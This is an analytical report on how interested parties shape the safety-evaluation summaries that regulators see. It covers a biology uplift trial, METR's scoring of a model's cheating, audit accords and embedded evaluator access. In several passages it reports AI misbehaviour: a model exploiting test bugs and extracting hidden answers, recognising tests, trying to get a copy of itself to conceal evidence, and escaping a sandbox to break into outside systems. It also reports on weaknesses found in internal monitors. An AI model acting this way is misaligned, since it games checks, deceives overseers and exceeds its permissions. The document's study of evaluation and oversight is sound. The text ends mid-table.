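# How developers, funders and auditors influence the summaries of AI safety evidence given to regulators

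## How safety test results reach a regulator, and who can shape them on the way

Developers of large AI models test whether the models could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, and whether they might act outside their operators' control. These tests, called evaluations, examine what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Regulators seldom see the raw results. They see a report, a summary of a report, or one sentence in a briefing, and by then the results have usually passed through several people with something at stake. This does little harm when the results are clear, but when competent people can look at the same data and disagree about the risk, the regulator's understanding of that risk depends heavily on who words the summary.

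A regulator can get different summaries of the same safety test, depending on what the writer chooses to report. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025, in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on lab tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet, and the rest could use the internet plus the leading language models of the day. Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) finished the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance alone could easily produce a gap that small, so a briefing could accurately state, in the statistical sense, that AI models do "not significantly raise" the chance that a beginner could make a virus. But so few people finished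 that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers afterwards pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. A second briefing could cite that estimate and state that AI probably helps beginners, by something like 40%. The writer of the first briefing chose an outcome, an analysis, a set of models now more than a year old, and the word "significantly", which a minister will probably read as "much".

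### From the test to the decision

The developer usually chooses the question first, though a funder or a government institute may do so instead. That choice largely determines the answer. Models do very well on written biology questions, in some cases better than experts, but Hong and colleagues found at most a modest benefit in laboratory work. A regulator who hears only about the written test will be more worried than one who hears only about the laboratory results.

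The developer's own staff may then run the test, or a third-party evaluator may, meaning a person or organisation other than the developer that runs or analyses evaluations. The test conditions affect what the result shows. The models in the virus trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the result applies more to the models themselves than to the products the public uses. Evaluators may also have too little time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and eventually got four days. It disclosed this under a voluntary standard, which states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A hurried evaluator can miss a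 capability, and someone reading the report can't tell whether the capability was missed or absent. Testing has also become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*.

In the next step, analysis, whoever holds the data decides which outcomes and participants to count. In the virus trial, the choice of participants determined whether a difference in cell culture success was statistically significant. Among all participants, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without, and the difference fell just short of the usual threshold (P = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference passed the threshold (P = 0.025). The researchers reported both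 results, but a team with less time or more at stake could have reported only one and defended that choice.

The developer usually controls publication of the results. With a new model, it issues a system card, which reports the model's evaluations and safeguards. It may also write a risk report, which argues how much risk its models or practices pose. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely tell from public documents the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. When developers do give outsiders access to non-public information, they mostly do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms few people see, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the outsiders' work.

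Academics, government institutes or expert panels may then combine several studies into one statement of what is known and how certain it is, a process called evidence synthesis. A prominent example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which is drafted by a team of more than 30 writers. Nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations comment on it, as do companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but the writers keep full discretion over the content. A synthesis can only use the evidence available to its writers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathers published AI test results into a common format, says that its records lack results nobody submits or collects, and that these probably differ systematically from the ones it has.

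A developer's policy staff, a panel's lead authors or a civil servant may then write the summary. Small differences in wording shift the burden of proof. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That phrase and "does not significantly raise the risk" can both be true of the same result when the range of uncertainty is wide. The first wording leaves the burden of proof with the developer, while the second puts it on the regulator.

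Finally, an official reads the summary and decides. *Evaluation Cards* deliberately does not judge whether a score is good enough for a safety or regulatory threshold, because the answer depends on the jurisdiction and the use. If the official lacks the time or expertise to make that judgment, whoever wrote the summary has in effect already made it. The official also has to weigh the risk of acting early, which may lock in measures that do not work, against the risk of waiting for conclusive data, which may leave people exposed to harm in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

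### What each party stands to gain or lose

Developers have the most at stake. They compete on capability and speed, and they also judge when their own systems are too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest and describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Developers also have reasons to want a credible outside check, which can catch a fault before it becomes an expensive incident and help sell a model to cautious customers such as government agencies. A developer can even benefit from an overstated risk, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable. Regulation may suit the biggest firms as well. When the Biden White House announced an earlier set of voluntary commitments in July 2023, ABC News' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*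 reported a worry among experts and smaller competitors that the rules then under discussion would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which could afford to comply. That worry was about incentives and is not evidence that any company exaggerated a result.

A single study can have funders with opposing interests. Two funders of the virus trial each had a representative on its advisory board: the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder of work against biological threats. The Forum's members sell the models, so they have an interest in a finding of low risk, while a foundation that exists to reduce biological danger can justify its work more easily if the danger is growing. The researchers consulted the board on the design, and the board authorised publication, though Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority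 over the design or conduct of the trial. The paper reports both the null result and the positive estimate, which is some reassurance.

Evaluators want AI companies to invite them back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two bills on AI auditors, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". This is a second-hand account, quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, but it is consistent with a written disclosure by METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks. NPR reported METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its partly free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with those companies. Evaluators may also be tempted in the other direction, because a frightening result brings press coverage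 and probably donations.

An auditor is an outside party that checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. This is a different job from an evaluator's, though one organisation can do both. Audit firms gain when governments decide that AI needs auditing, and gain more when the rules keep cheap competitors out. Desai (2026) wrote in Fortune (*Schellman CEO*) about a "giant loophole" in a White House agreement on AI audits, and Fortune told its readers that her firm sells the kind of service the article discusses. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a practising auditor made the related argument that a credible audit market protects the public and also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers may well be right, but their firms would benefit whether or not they are.

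Governments want both investment and security. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 Donald Trump promised he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. His administration also tests AI models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions with it, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the testing, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Center is part of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American industry. In December 2026, officials and AI companies together repeated the government's assessment that the companies' recent discoveries affecting cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord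 on Thursday* (2026). The assessment may be correct, but readers cannot judge it without the tests behind it, and the companies that made the discoveries helped to present it.

Advocacy groups have less access and less money, but they also prefer some results to others. A group that warns of catastrophe finds members and donors more easily after an alarming result, while a trade association has an interest in reassuring ones.

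### Fraud, slanting and unintended bias

Fraud means inventing, altering or hiding results to deceive. A developer that reports a test it never ran commits fraud. Deliberate slanting means knowingly selecting or wording true results so that readers reach a conclusion the whole evidence does not support. An official who had read all of the virus trial but quoted only the 5.2% and the 6.6%, because the minister wanted good news, would be slanting it. Unintended bias distorts a summary in the same way, but nobody means it to.

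Test results can be biased without bad faith, because an evaluation involves many judgement calls and people rarely scrutinise a welcome answer as hard as an unwelcome one. An analyst who hopes a model is safe, and sees it succeed at something dangerous, looks for a flaw in the test and often finds a real one. Had the model failed, she would have moved on to the next task. Each of her corrections is sound, but they all make the model look safer. Checking several outcomes can also mislead a team. If it checks five independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, and none has a real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A team that expects an effect will sincerely find that outcome the interesting one. Groups make the bias worse. Brundage and colleagues point to research in organisational psychology on "groupthink", in which members of a close-knit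 team keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings together.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Hong and colleagues publicly registered their main outcome before the participants started work, and the staff who judged and analysed the samples did not know which group each had come from. These precautions protect well against unintended bias in the analysis and make slanting easier to spot. They do not protect the briefing, because the person who writes it is not blinded. Detecting fraud requires an outsider who can inspect the underlying records. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for AI audits, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. It places the best current practice at the lowest level and describes the top two as not yet feasible. For now, then, an AI audit can catch honest mistakes and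 some careless claims, but a clean report is weak evidence that a developer is not deliberately deceiving the auditor.

### The White House Accord and the events of 2026

Other fields have long had these problems, but they became pressing in AI in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on computers) attacked real business and government websites while developers were testing their hacking ability. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the heads of leading companies then promised outside evaluation. Anthropic also invited a consulting firm's staff to work inside the company, and California passed laws on who may verify AI systems. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI).

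The Accord is voluntary. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to engage "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same thing. A committee of the company's board receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single method of testing, and that the companies will meet among themselves to establish standards. The law firm Arnold & Porter advises in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments of this kind can still come to shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

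Two details of the text matter more to a regulator than the signatures. First, the outside party assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, so the company could satisfy the clause without anyone independently testing how dangerous its model is. Second, the report goes to the company's board, so a government may hear only the company's own account of it unless a separate reporting duty applies.

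The timetable is also odd, because the auditors could be hired before the standards they would check against are in place. According to CNA, the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027.

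## Why the same results support different summaries

Evaluators usually have no agreed standard to follow, so they have to decide for themselves what counts as a good result. They choose which outcome matters most, how to score a test on which the model cheated or refused, how hard to try to draw out what the model can do, whom to compare its users with, and how much danger is too much. Some of these decisions affect what results the evaluation produces. Others are made afterwards and can reverse the conclusion even though the recorded results stay the same. Because honest evaluators disagree about all of these decisions, a dishonest one can usually find a respectable reason for the choices that lead to the conclusion they want.

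### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR reports a model's ability as a "50% time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes half the time. A horizon of ten hours does not mean that the model can run for ten hours, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. To get the figure, METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

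P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half.

For a strong model, the estimate depends heavily on a small number of long tasks, because only the longest can show where the model starts to fail. When METR (2026) announced the current set of 228 tasks, it estimated that 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Only five would take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

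In June 2026, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR tried three ways of scoring these attempts.

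| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | A sentence a regulator might get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | "The model can do software tasks that take a skilled person about a day and a half." |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | "The model can probably do tasks that take nearly two working weeks, though the evidence is thin." |
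| Success | over 270 hours | none reported | "The model can do tasks that take a person almost seven working weeks." |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, but each sentence in the last column reports a real calculation, so a writer could defend choosing any of them. The first makes Sol sound ordinary. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The third sentence makes Sol sound far ahead of every competitor.

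The intervals are of limited help. The range of 5 to 40 hours covers the uncertainty that remains once METR has decided to treat cheating as failure, but not the uncertainty about that decision. The estimates of 71 and 270 hours both fall outside it, and an official who saw only the first row would reasonably rule out 270 hours. The second row's interval is too wide to set a practical upper limit. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

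Ordinary statistical choices also matter, but much less in this case. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The treatment of cheating changed Sol's horizon by a factor of at least 24. Earlier, in a January post for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors had warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

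The right score depends on what the official wants to know. If the question is whether Sol can do a software engineer's job, cheating is a failure because the employer doesn't get a working program. But finding a hole in the test environment is close to the skill that matters for breaking out of a restricted computer system, and a failing mark hides it. There is also a case for leaving the attempts out, since nobody knows whether a model that cheated could have solved the task honestly. However, some of the cheating was on the long tasks, and losing those would weaken the estimate most.

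METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. Relying on other evidence is sensible when the main measurement fails. But a briefing that put "11.3 hours" next to METR's conclusion would suggest that the measurement supported it, and would hide that some of the evidence came from the developer.

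Summaries can also differ in how they count refusals. Suppose a model receives 100 dangerous requests, refuses 40 and completes 30 of the other 60. Its success rate is 30% if refusals count as failures and 50% if the evaluator leaves them out. The 30% figure describes how often a member of the public would succeed with the product. The 50% figure is a better guide to how often someone could succeed after finding a way around the refusals, provided the refused requests were no harder than the rest.

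### Two readings of the virus trial

The choice of outcome also affected how the trial of AI help for laboratory beginners could be summarized. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned them to the two groups. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks in a row: growing human cells, assembling DNA into two specified rings (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus.

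The difference between the groups (4 of 77, or 5.2%, with AI and 5 of 76, or 6.6%, without) is −1.4 percentage points. To see how much it could mislead, one needs the interval around it, which anyone can work out from those four counts. The method the researchers used, Newcombe's, starts with a 95% interval for each group: 2.0% to 12.6% for the people with AI, and 2.8% to 14.5% for the people without. It then combines the distances between each observed rate and the ends of its interval:

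lower limit = −1.4 − √((5.2 − 2.0)² + (14.5 − 6.6)²) = −9.9

upper limit = −1.4 + √((12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²) = +6.9

The result is compatible with anything from about ten fewer successes per hundred beginners to about seven more, an increase that would double the success rate of the group without AI. The trial found no evidence of a benefit on its main outcome, but its result is far from enough to show that there is none.

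The researchers had expected far more people to finish, and planned the trial's size on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. The pooled model they fitted afterwards estimated that AI made success on the three-task sequence 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. (A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model's assumptions hold.) That is close to the model's estimate of about 1.4 for a "typical" task, where it gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps. A simple count of completions gives 0.79 for the same three-task sequence, which suggests that AI made completion about a fifth less likely, rather than about a third more likely as the model estimated.

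The disagreement comes from the pooled model's assumption that AI's effects on the different tasks are related, which means encouraging results in cell culture raise the estimate for the whole sequence. The assumption is plausible, and with so few completions, some borrowing across tasks is probably the best anyone can do. But in the participants' chat logs, the AI models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, while in molecular cloning they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A reader who thinks the two tasks call for different kinds of help has reason to trust the pooled figure less.

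An official could receive this reassuring summary: "In the largest public trial of its kind, beginners with AI help were no more likely to complete the steps for making a virus than beginners with the internet alone." The summary omits that only nine people completed the steps, that the data are consistent with AI help doubling the chance of success, and that the AI models date from mid-2025.

Another official could receive an alarming summary: "Beginners with AI help got further at 21 of 22 stages of the work and succeeded at growing cells six days sooner, and researchers put the chance that AI helps at 86%." Every number comes from the paper, but the summary omits that no more people finished the sequence with AI help than without it, that the 86% comes from an analysis the researchers added after seeing the results, and that the researchers had supplied the laboratory and simplified some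 of the tasks. The "21 of 22" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth stage of a task has already passed the earlier ones, so the stages are far from independent.

A fairer summary would be that too few beginners finished for the study to show whether AI helped them make a virus, that AI probably helped somewhat with individual steps, and that newer models may do better or worse. It would be fairer still if it named the funders, who included the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio. The researchers also thank staff at six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for help with the study's design and operations.

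### How hard to push, and what to compare with

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. It includes writing better prompts, adding tools, allowing more attempts and training the people who use the model. If elicitation is weak, a model may score low even on tasks it can do.

The virus trial leaves it unclear whether beginners would have done better if they had made fuller use of the AI models. Some participants hardly used the models, while the heaviest user got through 1.4 million tokens (the short chunks of text that models process). Four in ten never uploaded an image, so the beginners may have missed much of what the models could do. Yet the participants who used the models more were not detectably better at cell culture, which suggests that extra use alone would not have helped. Hong and colleagues think that more skilled prompting might have, and caution against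 using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial measured what a fairly ordinary beginner gets from a chatbot, so a regulator worried about a small, determined group with a good AI engineer would need a different experiment.

Elicitation also affected the Sol result. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can change how often a model cheats. The horizon depended heavily on cheating, so an evaluator using slightly different instructions might have got a different horizon from the same model.

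The choice of comparison group matters just as much. In the virus trial, the group without AI could use the internet, but the researchers blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search engines, and allowed participants to read forums but not to post. That design was right for measuring what AI adds to a search engine. A developer releasing a new model will often prefer to measure what it adds to the models already on the market, which will usually be little. These small increases can add up even if no single release looks important. If each of seven successive models makes a dangerous task 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did, the seventh nearly doubles the original chance of success (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95).

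The conclusion also depends on how large an increase in success a regulator considers dangerous, which the data cannot determine. For a typical laboratory task, the pooled estimate has an upper limit of a 2.62-fold increase. If the regulator's threshold is a fivefold increase, the trial gives good grounds for reassurance about the models it tested. If the threshold is a doubling, the same interval does not settle whether the models exceed it.

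Thresholds with similar names are also easy to confuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treats Sol as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. METR published its judgement that Sol does not meet the more severe "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. A summary that cited METR as confirming OpenAI's below-High classification would claim too much, because a model below Critical can still be High.

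### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluators also have to decide how much weight to give good behaviour if the model may have recognised the test. METR saw substantial signs that Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. In an open statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching. If he's right, "the model behaved safely in testing" could mean that the model is safe, or that it behaves safely when it can tell someone is checking.

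METR's reading of Sol shows that even evidence of misbehaviour can support a reassuring conclusion. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected such incidents, because this suggested that the company's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it.

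The argument is reasonable, but it leaves regulators unsure what result would show that a model is safe, because visible misbehaviour counts as partly good news and a clean record as possibly bad news. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't settle the matter and that someone would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks for the sake of some very long-term goal.

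### Twenty-nine teams with the same football records

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) examined how far apart analysts can end up when none of them has a stake in the answer. Twenty-nine teams used the same records of football players and referees to test whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The records covered 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs. The organisers expressed each team's answer as an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darker-skinned player.

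The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Quoting only the two extremes exaggerates the disagreement, because 24 of the 29 estimates fell between 1.02 and 1.48, and the team that reported 2.93 gave an interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative.

The narrow intervals are more worrying than the wide ones. One team reported 1.03, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.05, and another reported 1.71, with an interval from 1.70 to 1.72. Someone who read only one of these results would think the answer was known to within a few hundredths. Like METR's range of 5 to 40 hours, each interval covers the uncertainty within one analysis but not the uncertainty about which analysis to use.

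The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Some adjusted for a player's club or league, and one team leader noticed that this might explain why some teams had found nothing significant. The teams then argued about whether the adjustment was legitimate, because the records gave only each player's current club and league, and many players had changed clubs during their careers. The organisers asked the ten teams that had made this adjustment to rerun their analyses without it, and let each team decide which version to keep.

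Silberzahn and colleagues found little evidence that the teams' results differed because of limited expertise, poor methods or prior beliefs. Teams with more statistical expertise disagreed among themselves about as much as the others. The analysts' ratings of each other's methods did not predict the results. Team leaders' initial beliefs were only weakly related to their findings (a correlation of 0.14, with an interval that includes zero), although 29 teams are too few to rule out a moderate influence.

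The finding gives regulators a reason not to assume bad faith when two evaluators disagree. But a company that wanted to report "no significant effect" could have hired any of the nine teams that found none, and truthfully said that qualified analysts did the work and other experts reviewed the method. Results would probably vary less between analysts in a randomised trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, because random assignment makes the groups similar and analysts have less need to adjust for background differences. Results from evaluations of AI agents also vary for other reasons, as the three scores for Sol show.

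### Registering the plan and reporting the alternatives

The usual remedy is to register an analysis plan in a dated public record before the results exist. The plan names the main outcome, the people or tasks to be included, and the statistical test, so readers can see if an evaluator later switches to a more convenient outcome.

The virus trial shows the value of registering a statistical test in advance. The significant cell culture result among regular attenders (P = 0.025) came from a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test, which also allows for the chance that AI made things worse, would have doubled the figure to about 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance. The researchers registered the one-sided test before the participants began work. If they had chosen it after seeing the data, a sceptic would have had good reason to complain.

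Registering an analysis plan does not make it the right one. Silberzahn and colleagues point out that registration would not have narrowed the spread of results in their study, because each team would have registered a different plan. A developer that knows the field well can often guess which defensible plan will make its model look good, and register that one.

The remedy is to report every defensible analysis. Silberzahn and colleagues recommend a "specification curve" or "multiverse analysis" when there is no money for 29 teams, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*. The analyst lists the reasonable options at each decision, runs all the combinations and shows the whole set of results. Three treatments of cheating, two ways of fitting the curve and two rules for excluding faulty tasks would give 3 × 2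 × 2 = 12 horizons for Sol. Readers could see that the treatment of cheating matters and, perhaps, that the other choices hardly do. METR did the most important part of this when it published all three scores. Its running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also links to analysis code and raw data so that outsiders can try alternatives.

Reporting every defensible analysis also has weaknesses. Somebody has to decide which analyses are defensible, and an interested party can pad the list with trivial variations on its favourite, so that 10 of 12 results appear to agree. The number of results that agree should not decide the conclusion, because one good analysis may deserve more trust than 11 poor ones. Reanalysing the data also can't fix weak elicitation or a badly chosen comparison group, which require new experiments.

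Evaluators should also say which results they planned and which they thought of later, as Hong and colleagues do by labelling their pooled estimate post-hoc. The post-hoc estimate still deserves weight, because the planned comparison in this trial rested on nine successes and provided very little evidence, while the later analysis used much more of the data. The label matters because the researchers had more freedom in the later analysis, so its result needs confirmation in a new trial. But the label is easily lost when someone shortens the paragraph to a sentence such as "AI makes success about 1.4 times as likely."

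### Can a fixed plan keep up with the models?

Developers and evaluators can object that the case for writing plans in advance comes from fields where the thing being studied doesn't change. Someone writing a plan in January can't know how a model released in June will cheat. An evaluator with four or five days to test an unfamiliar model needs to follow up unexpected results, and a rigid plan might require it to report a number it no longer believes.

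The objection is right about rigid plans, but good plans allow for changes. Hong and colleagues changed theirs several times. On the second day they added an easier pipetting standard because so few people were passing the original one. They replaced their planned statistical test because there were too few successes for it. After the trial ended, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original, which was unrealistic given the small quantities of DNA they had handed out. That last change would look bad if they had known which participants it helped, but they were still blind to who had used AI when they made it, and they reported it. They also added new AI models as the companies released them, including GPT-5 in August, and kept the same main outcome.

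Blinding is harder in most tests of AI models, because the evaluator generally knows which model it is running. It could still remove the model's name from the transcripts and have a second analyst decide what counts as cheating before anyone calculates a score. A plan can also include rules for surprises. For example, the evaluator could commit to reporting all three scores, with none in the headline, if the model cheats on more than a tenth of the long tasks. METR already had a usual rule, that cheating counts as failure. It reported the result under that rule and then explained why it didn't trust the result, which is roughly what one would want when a model behaves in a way the plan didn't anticipate. A standing plan takes no time out of a four-day test, and applying the same plan to each model makes the results comparable.

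Evaluators can't register the discovery of a new kind of misbehaviour in advance, though such discoveries may be the most valuable thing they produce. It makes sense to report these discoveries as exploratory and include a planned test for them in the next evaluation.

A harder problem is that a developer can test its model privately before anyone else has access to it. It can see how the model performs and only then register a plan or invite an outsider to carry one out. The date on the plan would be genuine, but it would be little evidence that the developer didn't already know the likely result. To detect this, an outsider would need to see the developer's records of earlier tests.

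## What developers let outside evaluators see and publish

Outside evaluators can see a developer's records of earlier tests only with the developer's permission, usually given in a contract. The contract determines which models and documents they can see, how long they have, whom they can talk to and what they can publish. These terms can block a finding before anyone starts writing a summary for a regulator.

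METR was under a non-disclosure agreement when it ran the evaluation that gave GPT-5.6 Sol three different scores. It disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. OpenAI allowed METR to report how often Sol had cheated, so developers with a right of approval do not always suppress bad news. But readers cannot tell whether an earlier draft was harsher, and an evaluator who knows that the developer's lawyers will read a draft may soften it in advance.

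Approval is the strongest right a developer can hold over a report, because the developer can use it to stop publication. A developer with a redaction right can only remove specified information. A developer with a right to comment can point out errors, but the evaluator decides whether to change anything. The word "review" can mean any of these, so an official who reads that a developer reviewed a report should find out which right the developer had.

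### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an API, a connection for sending requests to a model and reading its answers. For Sol, METR also got the model's unedited reasoning, a version without the usual guardrails, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. Such access can show evaluators a good deal about what a model can do, but little about whether the company would notice if the model misbehaved on company systems. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should work inside the company, with access comparable to that of the employees who assess the same risks.

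METR tried this first, at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator with only API access would almost certainly have missed it. This is good evidence that access changes what evaluators find, though it comes from one person's work on part of one system.

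METR and Redwood Research then did two separate jobs at OpenAI in July and August that an official could easily confuse. In one, they spent six days on site investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators asked for a fuller set of transcripts than OpenAI had first provided.

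CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the other job, a pilot test of that system from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the premises. The researchers found several new weaknesses and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI. The public got only a broad summary, as both organisations had agreed.

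OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They had also assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it. A briefing that said "outside experts found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, and the company has fixed them" would combine an independent finding with OpenAI's unverified claim, and most readers would attribute both to the experts.

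In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a six-member METR team. The team is in the highest of three tiers, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. The top tier adds employee-like access.

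METR also did a separate study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October. It overlapped with the new arrangement but had different redaction terms.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises their tasks. Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for success) and expects to test the monitoring again. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's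 own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models while OpenAI trains them.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in full. Most of Apollo's terms appear in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR discloses in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and tokens. The table lists the terms given in these accounts, with a dash where a term is not stated.

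| Arrangement (2026) | Access | Duration | Payment | Redaction and approval | Right to disclose redactions | Approval of evaluator's staff; escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, monitoring pilot (March) | One evaluator; part of the system that monitors internal agents | Three weeks | None | Sensitive information | – | – |
| METR at Anthropic, study of research speed | Data on training, computing power and unreleased models; staff interviews | 12 August to 29 October | None | Any non-public information | Yes | – |
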